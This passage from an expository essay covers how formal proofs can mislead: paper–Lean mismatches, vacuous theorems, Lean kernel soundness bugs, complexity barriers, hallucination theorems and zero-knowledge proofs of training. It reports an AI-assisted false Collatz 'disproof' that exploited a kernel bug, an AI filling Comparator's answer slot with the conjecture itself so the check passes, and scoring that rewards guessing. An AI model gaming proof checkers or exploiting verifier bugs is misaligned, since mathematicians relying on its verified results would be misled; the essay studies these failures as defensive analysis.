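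Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that a fluid flow can break down under an outside force. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the formal theorem holds either way. The differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper, because Lean has checked only the version in the code, just as it checked only the slightly weaker bound for 3-SAT.

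They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program ever stops, which no program can do in every case. If so, no AI can translate every text faithfully. But this result concerns arbitrary texts and doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

Buzzard's 13% isn't an error rate for translation either, since OpenAI hadn't presented those files as translations of the main theorems. A closer figure comes from *The Footprint Moved*, an audit by the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. AI agents compared each file with the sentences describing it and found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the file proves. They listed another twenty possible mismatches, mostly cases where the file proves something about its own definition of a thing and the page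 describes the thing itself. This is one site's own count. A proper error rate would need a random sample of translations and experts to compare each with its source. The share of translations that compile can't be used instead, because Karazoupis's statement compiles too.

In a long project, an agent repairing one part of a formalization can also silently move the whole proof away from the intended theorem, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *LeanMarathon*. Before any proving starts, a separate agent in their system compares the assumptions, definitions and conclusions of each target theorem with the original. This reviewer isn't allowed to edit anything. The system produced proofs that Lean accepted for all seven target theorems from two research papers, but that result doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses a bad translation.

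### Negative theorems that are too easy to prove

Karazoupis's mistake is obvious to anyone who prints the two primes for a target like 20, but a negative theorem includes nothing that a reader could print or run.

Mistakes in definitions also affect positive and negative claims in opposite ways. Suppose the formal definition of "circuit" accidentally leaves out many real circuits. A claim that some circuit does a task becomes harder to prove, and the author will probably notice when the proof fails. A claim that no circuit does the task becomes easier, because there are fewer circuits to rule out. In the extreme case nothing meets the assumptions at all, and the result is a vacuous theorem, which is true only for that reason. Here is one in Lean:

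```lean
theorem no_small_circuit (n gates : Nat) (h : gates < (1 / 2) * n)
    (Works : Prop) : ¬ Works := by simp at h
```

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `Works` can be any claim, such as "this circuit computes the permanent". The theorem covers no actual circuits, although it appears to prove that no circuit with fewer than n/2 gates works. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/2 is 0, and the assumption `h` is that the circuit has fewer than 0 gates. The command `simp` simplifies this to a contradiction, from which anything follows, so Lean would also accept the opposite claim, with `Works` in place of `¬ Works`. The list of axioms looks normal, and every kernel accepts the proof because it is valid. If the assumption used `n / 2` instead, some circuits would meet it and the proof would fail.

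A definition can also be too narrow without being empty. Suppose a formal model of sorting lets a method compare and swap only neighbouring items. In this model, "Sorting five items takes at least ten comparisons in the worst case" is a valid theorem, because a reversed list has ten pairs in the wrong order and each swap corrects only one. But seven comparisons are enough if a method may compare any two items. Similarly, a definition of "circuit" that accidentally covers only formulas makes lower bounds much easier to prove.

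An author can rule out a vacuous theorem by exhibiting something that meets its assumptions. The assumptions of a negative theorem are supposed to contradict each other, so the author has to show instead that each can hold separately. For a lower bound on the permanent, this means proving in Lean that some circuit is small enough and that some larger circuit computes the permanent. In the two-line example, the search for a small enough circuit fails immediately.

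An author can test whether a model is too narrow by proving that known methods work in it. The neighbour-swapping model fails this test because it cannot express the method that sorts five items in seven comparisons. For VP ≠ VNP, a natural test is whether the same definitions allow small circuits for the determinant. OpenAI's theorem on matrix multiplication includes such a test because it gives the exact exponent. Its proof has to include algorithms that get down to an exponent of 9/4 in the same model, so the theorem would be false in a model without the operations they need.

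Edge cases provide another quick test. Fermat's Last Theorem should fail for exponent 2, since 3² + 4² = 5². If a proof still compiles after someone changes "n ≥ 3" to "n ≥ 2", something is wrong with the definitions. Likewise, a formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute should not have a proof for number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because there the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. A wrong definition may still pass every test anyone thinks of, so someone also has to read the definitions.

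### What the automatic checks catch

Compiling the code can itself be difficult. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Code that compiles today may also fail under a later version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, though both worked again after repairs that didn't change the statements. A project should therefore record which version of Lean it was written for.

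A successful build is, by itself, weak evidence that a file proves what it appears to prove. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny files that all built without errors. One was legitimate, five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appeared to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six tricks, and rechecking the finished proof exposed another. The remaining three changed the meaning of the statement, and only reading the definitions exposed them.

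| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the axioms | Placeholders and added assumptions | Wrong definitions, kernel bugs |
| Rechecking the finished proof in a separate run | Code that skipped the kernel during the build | Wrong definitions, kernel bugs |
| Comparing the statement with a trusted copy | Altered statements and definitions | Mistakes in the trusted copy |
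| Rechecking with independent kernels | A bug in one kernel | Wrong definitions, bugs in every kernel used |
| Reading the definitions | Misstatements | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Lean's *Comparator* automatically compares theorem statements. Someone who wants a proof writes a trusted file that states the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. The other party supplies a file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds both files in an isolated sandbox and confirms that every definition used in the statement is identical in the two. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and rechecks the proof with the kernel. These checks work only if nobody has already compiled the other party's file on the same machine, because that could have altered the trusted copy.

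The trusted file also has to state the right problem, which is harder when the answer is left open. Suppose an AI system has to settle whether a conjecture is true. The trusted file might require it to fill in a statement X and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to X. X is meant to be "true" or "false", but the system can use the conjecture itself as X, and Comparator will accept this because every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of all such answers, possibly by a person.

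### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance, on July 25. It contained no "sorry", but it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

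A kernel that accepts a contradiction will accept a proof of anything, so the same bug could also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture. A genuine disproof might include a witness, such as a number whose sequence loops without reaching 1, which anyone could check with arithmetic. Without one, a reader has only the kernel to rely on.

The independent kernel nanoda had also accepted Kumar's proof. Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that already had a fix. He thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. According to the July 28 release notes from Lean (2026), the official kernel's bug could also get a false proof past Comparator.

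AI helped to find several other bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the July 22 release notes (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in the kernel. The August 10 release notes (Lean, 2026) list five bugs that could have let false proofs through, including the two from July. Two of the five also affected Comparator if it used only the official kernel. Other proof assistants had a similar run of bug discoveries, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

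Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses the Collatz case to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of no instance where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and nanoda had missed the Collatz error too. De Moura points out that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found. Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so these results don't contradict Paulson's point about the historical record. But they are good evidence that a second kernel can catch what the official one misses, if both are up to date.

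Since then, Lean's developers have added kernels that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof, which shows that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory and so can't contain a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

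Con-leche's consistency proof still depends on the official kernel, which checked it, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a flawed proof through. The proof also assumes that set theory itself is consistent, as most of mathematics does. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner showing that set theory, with added axioms about very large infinite sets, can stand in for a version of Lean's logic. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds, but in practice the current method for using external kernels can't handle the largest projects, one of which already has over 50 million lines.

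In November, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean, and people rushed to check it with con-leche. The hypothesis is a negative claim, that the Riemann zeta function has no nontrivial zeros off the critical line. Breitner writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. For now, a wrong or incomplete theorem statement is a much more likely problem than a kernel exploit.

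### An audit of the Fermat proof

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example of a thoroughly audited proof. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a comparator matched its statement to the one in mathlib. Buzzard, who had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem, then examined the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled it, which took nearly twenty times as long as compiling mathlib, and ran the standard checking tool.

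Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. Only unusual code could exploit the known kernel bugs, so he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it flagged and found that they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. He also noted that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness bugs in the version used. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

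Two parts of this audit are themselves negative claims that rest on a search by AI. An ordinary program could confirm the first, that the code contains no other unusual lines. The second, that this version of Lean has no bug the proof could exploit, is only as reliable as the models' ability to find such bugs, though they had just found several.

Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check its formal statement in a minute, even though the proof has 13 million lines. How much a person has to read depends on the definitions in the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The statement of a circuit lower bound usually takes longer to check, because the reader also has to go through the definitions of a circuit, its size and what it means for a circuit to compute a function.

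A mathematician who cites one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as if it were the general result from the literature could be claiming more than Lean has checked. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the code follows a 1995 exposition of the original proof, not the modern one he has been formalizing. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), Asher had one AI agent compare selected intermediate results with the papers they came from, and a second agent challenge its findings. Some of the formal versions cover only the curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences he investigated turned out to be a mathematical error, and they don't affect Fermat's Last Theorem.

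## Turning "this approach fails" into a theorem about a class of methods

A proof checker such as Lean needs a formal statement, and a report that an approach failed rarely contains one. Suppose an agent trains several neural networks to learn a hidden rule, none does better than guessing, and the agent reports that "neural networks can't learn this rule". To turn this into a theorem, a researcher has to replace "neural networks" with a defined class of methods and prove that every member of the class fails. The researcher then has to check whether the class contains the methods people had in mind, because it often doesn't and Lean can't detect the mismatch.

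### A rule that averages can't reveal

A parity is a good example of such a rule. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the rule depends on a secret set of positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^40 possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion.

Neural networks mostly learn from averages. To adjust a weight, the training program calculates how the error, averaged over many examples, would change with that weight. In 1993 Michael Kearns defined a class of methods that work this way, called statistical-query learners. Such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all inputs, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. The tolerance represents the chance variation in any finite sample, and the proof lets an adversary shift the average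 by any amount up to τ.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that gets 39 of the 40 positions right therefore scores no better than a random guess, so the learner can't use the scores to get closer to the answer.

To see how many queries this costs, write the labels as 1 and −1, and let χ_S(x) be the label that the parity on the set S gives to input x. Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part b(x) that multiplies it. If the inputs are uniformly random, the learner could calculate the average of the first part without asking. The average of the second part is

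b̂(S) = average over all x of b(x)·χ_S(x).

Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of the numbers b̂(S), summed over all 2^40 sets S, equal the average of b(x)², which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² sets can have |b̂(S)| > τ. The adversary reports zero for the second part of every query. That answer is within the tolerance for all the other sets, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

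With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities, so narrowing 1.1 trillion parities down to one takes about 1.1 million queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule as roughly 2^d·τ² queries for d bits, which is about 10^24 for 100 bits at the same τ.

A learner that sees individual examples can find the set almost immediately. In a three-bit example, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 1 for positions in the secret set and 0 for the others. If the input 110 has label 1, then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If 011 has label 1, then s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if 111 has label 0, then s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and third facts give s₃ = 1, so the second gives s₂ = 0, and the first then gives s₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, does the same for 40 unknowns. Fifty random examples without errors determine the set with probability over 99.9%.

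The theorem about statistical queries is still true. Gaussian elimination is outside the class, because it uses exact labels of single inputs.

Whether the class contains "neural networks" depends on how one trains them. If each step uses averages over a huge sample, every weight's adjustment is the answer to one query. A network with a million weights then makes a million queries per step, so the 40-bit bound would hardly limit it, but the 100-bit bound would. In practice, training programs update the weights after a small batch of examples, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves limits for training on noisy averages. It also proves that a network trained on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learner, including Gaussian elimination, if it starts from specially constructed weights. The agent's sentence about neural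 networks is therefore false as worded, even if none of the networks it trained would ever have succeeded.

Kearns introduced the class to study noise. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, all the averages that involve labels shrink by a known factor, and a statistical-query learner can correct for this. Gaussian elimination fails because a few false equations make its solution wrong. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman showed in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that statistical queries don't cover every method that tolerates noise. Their example was parities on only the first log n·log log n or so of n bits. There are too many of these parities to learn with a polynomial number of statistical queries, but another method learns them quickly from noisy examples by adding up small groups of examples chosen so that most of the bits cancel.

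### Proofs that relativise

Complexity theorists have also turned their failures into theorems. After years without a proof that P differs from NP, they began to define certain kinds of proof and show that no proof of those kinds could work. They call such a theorem a barrier.

The oldest barrier concerns oracles. A proof relativises if it still works when every program can consult the same oracle. Proofs that only run programs and compare their outputs usually relativise, because they don't depend on how the programs work inside. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described two oracles that give opposite answers to the P versus NP question. The first solves any PSPACE problem in one step, which makes P and NP equal because both can then solve everything in PSPACE. The second contains at most one of the 2^n strings of each length n, and the problem is to decide whether it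 contains one. Checking a given string takes one query, so the problem is in NP, but a fast program can query only a tiny share of the strings and will usually miss the right one. No relativising proof can therefore settle P versus NP.

The proof that IP = PSPACE avoided this barrier because it turns the clauses of a problem into polynomials, and an oracle has no clauses to convert. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had earlier constructed an oracle relative to which coNP is not contained in IP, as Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*. In 1990, an interactive proof that a list of clauses has no solution showed that coNP is contained in IP when there is no oracle. The oracle result was correct, but it concerned how the containment could be proved and gave no reason to think the containment false.

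BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve quickly with a small chance of error. It lies inside PSPACE, which equals IP, so the result of a quantum computation always has an interactive proof. In a similar case from September 2026, *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an oracle relative to which BQP is not contained in IP.

For each n, the oracle contains two lists of 2^n plus and minus signs. The lists are either independent and random, or related so that one resembles the Fourier transform of the other. A quantum computer can test for this relation with one query, accepting with probability (1 + c)/2, where c measures the resemblance. For related lists, c is almost always at least 1/4, which gives a probability of at least 62.5%, while the probability for independent lists is almost always at most 53.1%. Repeating the test a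 fixed number of times, regardless of n, therefore separates the two cases.

An ordinary verifier can't tell related lists from independent ones, even with help from an all-powerful prover. Bouland and colleagues write the verifier's chance of accepting as a formula in which every coin flip becomes an average and every reply by the prover becomes a maximum. They smooth out the maxima and show that the difference in the formula's value between related and independent lists shrinks exponentially with n. ChatGPT 6 Astra produced the idea behind the first version of this proof, which dealt with a more complicated pair of distributions, and the team extended and simplified it. A follow-up, *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), proves the same result for quantum computers that never make an error.

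The known interactive proof for quantum computations requires a prover far more powerful than a quantum computer. Researchers would like one in which the quantum computer itself can be the prover. Bouland and colleagues conclude from the barrier that any such protocol needs an ingredient that doesn't relativise. Urmila Mahadev's 2018 protocol has one, because it assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. Anyone looking for a protocol without that assumption knows that treating the quantum computation as a black box won't work.

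The exact definition of the class matters here too. Aaronson and colleagues found an interactive proof for BQP that does relativise, using several provers who can't communicate. The two results together gave the first oracle that separates one prover from many, which Fortnow had asked for in his 1989 thesis (p. 40). The kind of oracle also matters. Researchers had assumed that a proof that fails with quantum oracles, which act on quantum states, would also fail with ordinary ones, but *A Cautionary Note on Quantum Oracles* (Agarwal and Kundu, 2025) gives a counterexample.

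An oracle result can be far from the truth about the classes themselves. Interactive proofs can verify that a program halts when the provers share quantum entanglement, even though no algorithm can decide this in general. Yet *The Acrobatics of BQP* shows that, relative to a random oracle, such proofs do not exist for every problem in PP, a class inside PSPACE.

### Algebrisation and natural proofs

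The proof of IP = PSPACE suggested that arguments using polynomials might get past the oracle barrier, and perhaps even prove P ≠ NP. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson defined a barrier for these arguments too, and proved that no algebrising argument can settle P versus NP. An oracle answers questions about strings of 0s and 1s, and one can choose a low-degree polynomial that gives the same answers on 0s and 1s but also has values at other numbers. An argument algebrises if it still works when one side may consult the oracle and the other may consult the polynomial. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) uses their result that one half of IP = PSPACE algebrises, meaning that a verifier with the polynomial can check any PSPACE computation that uses the oracle.

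The third barrier, natural proofs, is about lower bounds on circuit size. A proof of such a bound often uses a property and shows that the hard function has it while no function with small circuits does. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof natural if a large share of all functions have the property and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, which has 2^n entries for n input bits.

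Many cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute functions whose truth tables no test of this kind can distinguish from those of random functions. A natural property would distinguish them, because random functions often have the property and functions with small circuits never do. So if the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that a function needs circuits of more than polynomial size. A natural proof of the circuit version of P ≠ NP would break a kind of cryptography that can only be secure if P ≠ NP. Unlike the two oracle barriers, the natural proofs barrier depends on an unproved negative claim, that no such test can tell those functions from random ones.

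Diagonal arguments avoid this barrier because their property belongs to one specially constructed function and need not apply to many others. In 2010 Ryan Williams combined such an argument with an analysis of the circuits' structure to prove that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, has no small circuits of a restricted type called ACC. He found an algorithm that checks whether any input makes an ACC circuit output 1, and it runs slightly faster than trying every input. If all of NEXP had small ACC circuits, this algorithm would speed up certain long computations beyond a limit that a diagonal argument had already established. The algorithm depends on what the gates do, so it wouldn't work on an oracle. In *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, Aaronson sees a hint of a duality between algorithms and impossibility proofs in this work and, in a different way, in Ketan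 Mulmuley's.

### Where the VP ≠ VNP proofs stand

The two November proofs also end with diagonal arguments, and Aaronson thinks this should be how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier. He expects they also avoid an arithmetic version of the oracle barrier, but wrote the day after their release that he couldn't yet explain how. It was never clear how firmly the natural-proofs barrier applied to arithmetic circuits. For polynomials in VP with bounded coefficients, researchers had already found efficient tests of the kind the barrier would forbid, though comparable tests exist for VNP too.

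Fortnow describes the structure of Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity. The proof splits into two cases using a variant of Strassen's tool for comparing the difficulty of algebraic tasks. A rank argument handles one case and diagonalisation the other. The proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, although Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had built a research programme on it whose first goal was to separate the permanent from the determinant.

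Fortnow doesn't think the proof provides a technique for ordinary computation, because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker. Trying random numbers can show whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero, since a nonzero polynomial of low degree is rarely zero at a random point. The corresponding question for logic circuits, whether any input makes the output 1, is NP-complete even for two-layer circuits. 张 reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge is more positive. Gur considers the proofs far beyond earlier techniques and a powerful tool for studying hardness, but says researchers still have to find out how widely the tool applies.

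### Black-box separations in cryptography

Cryptographers have also proved barriers to building one tool from another. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Key agreement lets two people who have never met settle on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that no black-box construction turns every one-way function into key agreement. A construction is black-box if it uses only the function's outputs, never its code, and its security proof treats the attacker in the same way.

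In their argument, the one-way function is a random oracle that everyone can query, and the attacker has unlimited computing power but a limited number of queries. Ralph Merkle had invented a scheme in 1974 that works in this setting. Alice picks a million random numbers below a trillion and publishes the function's output for each. Bob tries random numbers below a trillion until one gives an output on her list, which takes about a million tries, and tells her which output it was. Both then know the number that produced it, but an eavesdropper has to try about half a trillion numbers to find it. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later proved that this is essentially the best possible. If the honest parties make n queries, an attacker needs only about n², which is a much smaller gap than cryptographers want.

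A construction that uses the code of its ingredients is outside the class. In 2017 Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg built identity-based encryption, where a person's email address can serve as the encryption key, from the standard Diffie–Hellman assumption. Earlier black-box separations had made this seem impossible. Their construction has users run encrypted copies of the underlying calculations, which requires the code for those calculations. The separations remain true, as does Impagliazzo and Rudich's, but a cryptographer who took them to mean that no construction could exist would have given up on a solvable problem.

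### Theorems that language models must hallucinate

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that hallucination is inevitable, meaning that for some choice of correct answers, every language model answers infinitely many questions wrongly. Their proof is a diagonal argument. They list the models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and the questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, then define the correct answer to q_k as some text that none of the first k models gives in response. Model h₅ is then wrong about q₅ and every later question, and likewise each model h_k is wrong from q_k onward.

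The theorem assumes that a program can list the models, that every model finishes its answer, and that each question has exactly one correct answer, with anything else counted as a hallucination. The correct answers come from a function designed so that every listed model gets some of them wrong, so the theorem doesn't show that any model must be wrong about chemistry or someone's birthday.

It also doesn't show that a model has to state falsehoods, because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A program that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. In 2025, Adam Kalai (who also worked on the parity result) and three co-authors gave a more useful example: a program that answers using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Either program is a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is unavoidable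 for all systems.

A 2023 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala is closer to how real models work. It applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities for statements roughly match how often such statements occur. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, there is about a 20% chance that the next such fact will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data. Nothing in that data shows which of these are right, so nearly all of this probability goes to wrong dates, and the model generates false birthdays about 20% of the time. This holds for a model that generates text in proportion to its probabilities, but further training can teach the model to abstain instead.

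Kalai and his co-authors argue that many tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore raises its expected score by guessing. If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would help only above 75% confidence.

Even a model that is allowed to abstain has a provable limit. Suppose a model answers questions of the form "does this program ever stop?" with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong. It must then output "I don't know" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of the right answers for them would produce a program that can decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. This version makes fewer assumptions about the model,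 but it reaches the less alarming conclusion that a model that never makes things up will sometimes be unhelpful.

### Narrow classes and wide ones

Anyone who turns "this approach fails" into a theorem faces a dilemma. A narrow class makes the claim easier to prove, but the claim may leave out the methods that matter. A wide class gives a claim worth having, but the claim may be false or beyond anyone's ability to prove. Parities show both sides:

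| Learners | Labels | "No fast learner finds every parity" |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical-query learners | Correct or noisy | Proved |
| All programs | Correct | False, because of Gaussian elimination |
| All programs | Noisy | Unproved |

A proof for the last row would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast program could find the parity that fits the most labels. With enough examples, that parity would be the hidden one.

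In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every efficient algorithm fails, a class that includes neural networks with any possible set of weights. He points out that nobody really understands why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares pointing language models at the problem to cavemen working together to reach the moon, and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

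A commenter called Patrick objects that people could have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, since a proof has to cover every way of arranging spheres in space. He also expects AI to do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics within months. He is right that the size of the class can't be the whole obstacle, because the sorting bound also covers infinitely many methods. Its proof relies on a quantity that stays small for every method that makes few comparisons. The barriers show that several obvious ways of finding such a quantity for all fast programs can't work, but one may still exist. Patrick's point about the speed of AI is also a fair reason to be less certain than Fortnow about the timing.

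Wide classes are also laborious to define formally. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a program that combines several polynomial-time results with simple bit operations. The combination also takes polynomial time, which is so obvious on paper that Fortnow left it out of an earlier write-up. But proving it in Lean for Turing machines, the standard model of computation, is very complicated. Such formal work is possible, as OpenAI has since released a Lean proof that three classes of problems solvable with very little memory are equal.

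A theorem about a class of methods can't be replaced by a procedure that takes any program and certifies whether it fails at a given task, because Rice's theorem shows that no such procedure exists. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program fails to sort lists. Take any program P, and write a program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a standard method. Q sorts lists if P stops, and otherwise never starts sorting. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore always reveal whether P stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the same for every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

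It is also impossible to write a procedure that eventually confirms the failure of every failing program, even if it may run forever on working ones. With such a procedure, we could run P while applying the procedure to Q. Either P would stop, or the procedure would eventually confirm that Q fails, which would tell us that P never stops. If every failing program had a Lean proof of its failure, a search through all possible Lean proofs would be such a procedure. So, provided that Lean proves nothing false, some programs fail to sort lists but have no Lean proof that they fail.

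## Negative claims about programs, trained networks and the physical world

No procedure can certify the failure of every failing program, but anyone can run one program on one input and check the result. Others can check the claim "this run scored below the baseline" in the same way, because a training run is a finite computation that they can repeat.

### Confirming the result of a run

Two runs with the same code, data and random seed often give different scores because computers round. With exact arithmetic, the scores would always match. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a small example in which the order of operations changes the result. Computed from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, because 2^53 + 1 has one binary digit too many to store. The same sum reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

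A graphics chip divides a long sum among many small processors and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. This can change the last digit of the result, and thousands of training steps can amplify the difference until two runs with the same seed end with different scores. If a rerun scores 61.4% instead of the reported 61.2%, it neither confirms nor refutes the report, and researchers have to measure how much scores vary between runs, as they would for any noisy result. Programmers can prevent this variation by forcing a fixed order of operations, but this usually slows training.

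Exact reproducibility also lets a referee settle disputes with little computation. Suppose two labs run the same 100,000 training steps and get different scores. If each lab saved a short fingerprint of the weights after every step, the referee can compare the fingerprints at step 50,000, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. After 17 comparisons the referee knows the first step where the labs differ and has to rerun only that step. The method fails if the hardware doesn't give reproducible results, because two honest labs may then disagree from the first step.

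An outsider can't rerun a computation if the weights or data are secret, but a zero-knowledge proof can still convince a verifier that it gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one set of weights, and then writes the computation as equations between whole numbers. A matrix product is a collection of long sums, which the prover can justify with random spot checks like those in the interactive proof about the six points. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

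Checking such a proof takes at most a few seconds, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) report these proving times, which are for different machines and security levels. A token is a word or part of one.

| Computation | Time to prove it |
|---|---|
| Running a 13-billion-parameter model once on 2,048 tokens | under 15 minutes |
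| Generating text with a 31-billion-parameter model | about 0.02 seconds per token |
| One fine-tuning step that changes a small add-on to a model of 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| One full training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier | about 15 minutes |
| The main operations in scoring a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The fine-tuning proofs take about a thousand times as long as the steps themselves. At that rate, a short run of 1,000 steps would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that full training is harder still to prove because it is long, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves randomness. Randomness is a particular problem for negative claims because a prover that can choose the seed can try a hundred seeds and prove only the worst result.

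In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks the test data, and the trainer proves the model's score on them without proving the training run. This order stops the trainer from tuning the model to the test. But someone who wants a rival's method to look useless could train it badly, commit to the resulting model and produce a valid proof of its low score. A proof of the whole training run would at least tie the score to stated settings, which a reader could criticise.

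Both kinds of proof are usually about a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so the proved score can differ slightly from the original model's.

### What a finite grid covers

If the runs are reliable, checking every setting in a finite grid proves a claim about that grid, just as listing all the colourings of six points proves a claim about those colourings. For example, running each of the sixty combinations of learning rate, ranking method and model size once, with the same fixed seed, shows whether any of those runs gained more than a point. A claim about the average over all seeds would still need statistics.

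Testing sixty settings does not prove anything about a sixty-first. If training fails to improve at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01, it may still improve at 0.003. Ruling that out would require a proven limit on how fast the score can change with the learning rate. Each test would then also limit the possible scores at nearby learning rates, and a fine enough grid would cover the whole range. Nobody has such a limit for training deep networks in general, and a slightly higher learning rate can make a run collapse. Once a network is trained, however, its output is an explicit formula in its inputs, and it is possible to prove limits on how fast the output changes with the inputs.

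### Proofs about trained networks

A small change to a picture, too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The claim that no small change to this input alters the answer covers infinitely many inputs, so testing can't prove it. Here is a tiny network with two inputs, a and b:

f = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b).

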